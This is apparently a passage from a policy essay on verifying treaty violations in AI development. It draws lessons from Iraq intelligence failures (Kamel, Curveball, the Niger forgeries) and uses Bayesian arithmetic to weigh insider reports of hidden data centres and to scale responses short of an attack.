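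Kamel's departure led Iraq to release evidence before he had told the inspectors anything. In July Iraq had admitted making biological agents in bulk, but not putting them into weapons. On 20 August, as Rolf Ekéus, the head of UNSCOM, was on his way to Baghdad airport, Iraqi officials took him to a chicken farm that they said belonged to Kamel. The Independent reported that the farm held 147 boxes of documents. Iraq also handed over hundreds of thousands of pages on its secret nuclear programme, according to the United Nations (1995). The CIA later concluded that Iraq's leaders had feared what Kamel would reveal and decided to disclose it first. The United Nations (1999) explained that the inspectors came to divide their whole record into the periods before and after his departure.

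Ekéus and two colleagues met Kamel in Amman on 22 August. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* records him saying, "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." He said that Iraq had kept blueprints and moulds for making missiles, and that Saddam's guards were hiding two Russian launchers. An inspector objected that UNSCOM had found no traces of destroyed biological weapons. Kamel was vague about when they were destroyed, saying first that it was after the inspectors arrived and then that it was before. He also denied that Iraq had started a crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel, although his government had told the inspectors about it.

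The inspectors kept the interview confidential. Shortly before the 2003 invasion, *Newsweek* revealed what Kamel had said about the weapons. A CIA spokesman called its report "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue", according to Democracy Now!. Most American media ignored the story. Nobody could question Kamel again, because he had returned to Iraq in February 1996 and members of his clan had killed him within days.

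Investigators found after the invasion that Kamel was broadly right. His claim was hard to check because Iraq had lied for years, and had secretly destroyed many of the weapons and then got rid of the evidence. A 2006 CIA review, obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), blamed the agency's analysts for failing to see events from the Iraqi side. According to extracts in Time, Iraq's "clumsy but genuine" steps towards openness seemed to confirm that it was good at hiding things. Each new admission proved that the previous denial had been false.

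### Curveball

After UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, Western intelligence agencies were desperate for new sources, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. Rafid al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, told German intelligence that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile laboratories, and that he had been present in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers. The Germans passed his claims to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

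In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, largely because of an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball. Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile weapons laboratories Curveball had reported to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, but they did not exist. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that almost every possible check had gone wrong.

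| Check | How it failed |
|---|---|
| Establishing who he was | The DIA unit that circulated his reports thought this was the analysts' job |
| Questioning him directly | Germany refused access, saying that he would not talk to Americans and spoke no English; an American who met him once found his English excellent |
| Testing the technical details | Analysts took precise detail as a sign of truth, though some of it was available in published sources |
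| Comparing his story with satellite images | The images showed a wall across the trailers' supposed route; analysts suggested that Iraq had put it up to deceive satellites |
| Finding other sources | Three people gave one report each; the DIA had already declared one of them a fabricator but never withdrew his report |
| Passing on doubts | CIA officers' criticisms became milder in writing and as they moved up the agency, and nobody told Powell |

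In the autumn of 2002 a German official told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that Germany would deny having said so. The division chief thought this was "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence. That December an operations officer argued at a CIA meeting that nobody should rely on Curveball. The specialist on Iraqi biological weapons disagreed and won the argument, partly because she knew the reports best.

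A summary of that meeting said American contractors had copied the laboratory design and found that it worked. But *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that Milton Leitenberg investigated and concluded that the contractors had apparently produced only drawings. Powell later told the Security Council that other sources had corroborated Curveball's account, as quoted in Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*.

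After the invasion, investigators interviewed Curveball's former supervisors and learned that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret project began there. Travel records showed that he was abroad at the time of the supposed accident. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports in May. Ordinary staff and travel records had discredited him, but the Americans obtained them only by occupying the country. Germany had an earlier chance to reject his story. According to DefenceTalk, Curveball later said that he had retracted it when German officials confronted him with a denial from his former boss, but that they still took him seriously.

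The CIA thought Janabi had lied to get asylum. In 2011, according to RFE/RL, he said he had wanted to bring down Saddam's government. One CIA officer had noticed in 2002 that Janabi became less helpful once he had the right to stay in Germany. A host country can reduce the temptation to exaggerate by deciding an asylum claim on the danger the person faces rather than on how interesting their story is.

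### How much should one report change a verifier's mind?

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, gives a way to work this out. It is simplest with odds. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, since there is one chance that the claim is true for every 19 that it is false. A report changes the odds as follows:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of such a report if the violation is real ÷ chance of such a report if it is not).

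Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 5% chance that the engineer's government has a hidden data centre. A report like hers would appear 20% of the time if the data centre exists, and 2% of the time, through mistakes or lies, if it doesn't. The report is therefore 10 times more likely if the data centre exists, which raises the odds that it does to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%. The verifier should take her seriously but still think she is probably wrong.

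In wartime the enemy's intelligence service has a strong motive to invent such a report, and exiles may invent one on their own. If the chance of a false report rises from 2% to 10%, a report is only twice as likely when the violation is real as when it is not. The table shows the effect of this change, and of a second report.

| Starting belief | Evidence | Odds | Resulting belief |
|---|---|---|---|
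| 5% | One report, 10 times likelier if true | 10 to 19 | 34% |
| 5% | One wartime report, twice as likely if true | 2 to 19 | 10% |
| 5% | Two independent reports, each 10 times likelier if true | 100 to 19 | 84% |
| 5% | Two such reports from the same original source | 10 to 19 | 34% |
| 20% | One wartime report, twice as likely if true | 1 to 2 | 33% |

A second report from the same source adds no evidence, because the verifier would receive it whether or not the first was true. By this reasoning, Curveball's 100 reports should count as one. The commission warned that a steady stream of reports on one topic can look like confirmation even when they all come from the same person. Two colleagues of the engineer may also have heard the same rumour, so the verifier needs to ask each of them how they know.

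The last row shows the danger of starting with more suspicion. A state at war has more reason to cheat, so the verifier may start from 20%. One weak report then raises its belief to 33%, almost as high as a good report would in peacetime, but most of that belief comes from the verifier's existing suspicion. Similarly, the American analysts assessing Iraq believed Curveball largely because he told them what they already expected.

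A failed search should also lower the verifier's belief in the report, because a successful one would have raised it. Suppose that belief is 34%, and inspectors search the warehouse in a way that would find the chips 80% of the time if they were there. If they find nothing, the odds fall to a fifth of what they were, and the belief drops to about 10%. The CIA reasoned the other way about Curveball's laboratories, telling a senior official that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden".

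Kamel's statement should have lowered the odds in the same way. If officials were 80% sure that Iraq still had weapons, and thought he was four times as likely to say what he did if the weapons were gone as if they remained, their confidence should have fallen to 50%. That would have been a good reason to look again, though it would not have cleared Iraq.

These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones accurately. The calculation is useful mainly because the verifier has to state how likely a false report is and whether two sources are independent.

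### What could confirm a claim about AI?

The engineer saw the thousands of chips herself, but she heard about the forbidden model only from a colleague. Inspectors should therefore concentrate on the chips, which are also easier to find. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, keeping that many chips outside a monitored site is already a violation, so nobody would have to prove what the chips were computing.

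Baker and colleagues find that the chips and electricity needed for AI development leave a relatively large physical trace, while training data and algorithms leave a small one. A verifier could look for several kinds of evidence.

Power use could help show whether a supposed cold store is running AI chips. A thousand H100s need roughly a megawatt, which a large cold store might also use. But a cold store's demand should rise in hot weather, whereas a training run draws nearly the same power day and night for weeks. In a war, a warehouse that keeps its electricity when the surrounding district loses power would also stand out. However, the state controls the meter readings and could spread the chips over several buildings.

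Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, suggests comparing authenticated records of chip use with inventories of who has the chips. If an importer can't account for 4,000 chips it bought shortly before the engineer saw the racks, that supports her story with evidence that doesn't come from her. But smuggled chips would not be in the records, and a government under bombardment could say that missing chips had burned.

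Staff movements can support an insider's report. A frozen food business is an unlikely reason for network engineers and AI researchers to all move to the same small town. But people move for many reasons in wartime, so this evidence is weak by itself.

Several weak pieces of evidence can make up for a weak wartime report. Suppose the report is twice as likely if the data centre exists as if it doesn't, the pattern of electricity use is three times as likely, and the missing chips are four times as likely. Together they multiply the odds that the data centre exists by 24, which raises the verifier's belief from 5% to about 56%. This calculation works only if the three pieces of evidence are independent. If the enemy supplied both the report and the electricity data, the verifier should count them as one source.

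### Forged documents

Code and internal documents could show what the chips were doing, but they are the easiest evidence to fake. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome papers describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The CIA did not examine them properly for months. When the IAEA received copies, it quickly saw they were forgeries. They contained misspellings and false signatures, and one mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

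A forger with a modern AI model could avoid those mistakes and produce thousands of consistent emails, invoices and training logs in an afternoon. In 1995 the quantity of paper that Iraq handed over was some evidence that it was genuine, because faking it all would have taken an enormous amount of work. Quantity is now much weaker evidence. Good forgeries also make it easier for a guilty government to dismiss a real document as the work of an AI.

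A document is useful if it contains details the verifier can check elsewhere. A chip manufacturer can look up serial numbers, and a foreign supplier may remember delivering the electrical transformers the document lists. Inspectors could also rerun part of a leaked training program to see whether it produces the leaked model. A match would show that somebody had trained the model, but not who did it or where.

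Interviewing the source may be a better test than reading the files. During the interview in Amman, an IAEA official showed Kamel the first page of a letter about the nuclear programme, supposedly addressed to him. Kamel called it false and pointed out errors. The inspectors had already concluded that it was false, so showing it to him also tested his honesty, and someone eager to please might have said it was real. A verifier could test the engineer in the same way by showing her a plan of the warehouse with a door in the wrong place. This method does not work if she sends an anonymous message, so her report may be hardest to believe when she uses the channel that protects her best.

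### Responses short of an attack

A verifier who is 34% sure of a violation has options between doing nothing and calling for an attack. Baker and colleagues list five responses to ambiguous evidence, in rough order of severity, but do not discuss which would remain possible in a war.

| Response | What it involves | In a war |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Experts on a permanent commission ask the state to explain | Possible through a neutral country |
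| Focused investigation | More inspections, interviews and satellite time for the suspected site | Satellites and suppliers abroad remain; visits need consent |
| More intrusive checks | Tests reveal more than a yes or no, and inspectors may eventually read the code | Very unlikely |
| Precautionary pause | The state switches off some or all of its AI data centres during the inquiry | Unlikely if the army uses them |
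| Partial penalty or threat | Members impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability | Possible, but weak if sanctions are already in force |

Even the mildest response, in which the verifier only asks about a particular warehouse, could endanger the engineer. Her government will wonder who mentioned the warehouse, just as it would after an inspection. Asking about 20 buildings at once would be safer.

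A focused investigation is the most useful of the five because it should produce better evidence whether the report is true or false. It also takes up the inspected state's time and effort, which gives an honest state a reason to keep its records in order. More intrusive checks can begin with the state's own employees, who already know its secrets, before any foreigner reads the code.

A pause reassures the verifier only about declared data centres. The undeclared chips in the warehouse would keep running unless the government admitted they existed. Partial penalties are meant to stop a state from committing several doubtful violations that add up to a serious one. But they sometimes punish innocent states, and they may not deter a country that is already fighting for its survival.

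War therefore removes most of the responses between asking a question and using force. Neutral members could preserve some of them by agreeing in peacetime that their own inspectors would visit a suspected site and keep its location from the enemy. Daley's proposed agreement would also define a serious breach and its consequences in advance. This would avoid arguments during a war, but it could not get inspectors into the site.

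### Ignoring a true report or attacking on a false one

Suppose that only two choices remain, to attack the warehouse or leave it alone. Let p be the probability that the report is true. An attack causes less harm on average if

p × harm of ignoring a real violation > (1 − p) × harm of attacking on a false report.

If the chance of a real violation is 34%, ignoring one would have to be almost twice as bad as a mistaken attack to justify attacking. At 10%, it would have to be more than nine times as bad. At 84%, an attack could be justified even if a mistaken one were five times as bad as ignoring a real violation. This calculation is too favourable to the attacker, because it assumes that the bombs would end the programme and that a justified attack would do no harm of its own.

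People who believe a forbidden model could kill everyone may conclude that even a small probability justifies an attack. If ignoring a violation is more than 19 times as bad as a mistaken attack, the original 5% suspicion is enough, and the verifier doesn't need the engineer's report. But the same argument would justify bombing every other building that aroused a 5% suspicion. It would also reward liars, because the less evidence a government needs before it attacks, the more its allies and the target's enemies gain from inventing some.

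The invasion of Iraq shows how much harm a mistake can do. Time put the dead at 4,486 American and 318 allied troops, and untold thousands of Iraqis. Iraq's alleged weapons were the main reason the American and British governments gave for the war, though Curveball did not cause it by himself.

Waiting is also risky, because a forbidden training run could finish in far less than the four years the Americans took to establish that Curveball was lying. Before 1991, American agencies had made the opposite mistake of badly underestimating Iraq's nuclear programme, and their embarrassment made them readier to believe the worst later.

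A sensible policy would match the response to the strength of the evidence. At a probability of 10%, the verifier can redirect a satellite and question suppliers, since both cost little and do little harm if the report is false. At 34%, it has good reason to seek an inspection. An attack can't be undone, so it should require at least two independent kinds of evidence, one of them physical, and a serious attempt to prove the report wrong.

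How much doubt to accept is a political judgement that no calculation can settle. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were judgements of this kind. The negotiations for a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed that year left underground tests legal.

### What if leaders explain the evidence away?

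Even sound verification may have no effect, because other people decide what to do with the findings. A neutral government that buys gas from the engineer's country could dismiss her as another Curveball. Her country's enemy, wanting a reason to attack, could accept her story without checking it. Daley also warns that opponents of an agreement at home can use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance.

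Analysts can explain away contrary evidence without political pressure. The 2005 commission found no evidence that politicians had pushed analysts to change their judgements about Iraq, yet the analysts explained away the wall in the satellite pictures. The commission also reported that CIA managers were slow to give up on Curveball, partly because they worried about how it would look to their superiors.

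Some procedures would make officials less likely to rely on a false report. Before a search, analysts could write down what result would lower their confidence. Every summary could state how many original sources it relies on, and anyone who withdraws a report could be required to notify everyone who used it. An official who doubts a source could have the right to tell the decision-maker directly.

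It also helps to show the evidence to people who have not already taken a position on it, as the IAEA's quick assessment of the Niger papers suggests. But these reviewers can only give advice. The IAEA told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that the papers were fake, and the invasion of Iraq began 13 days later.
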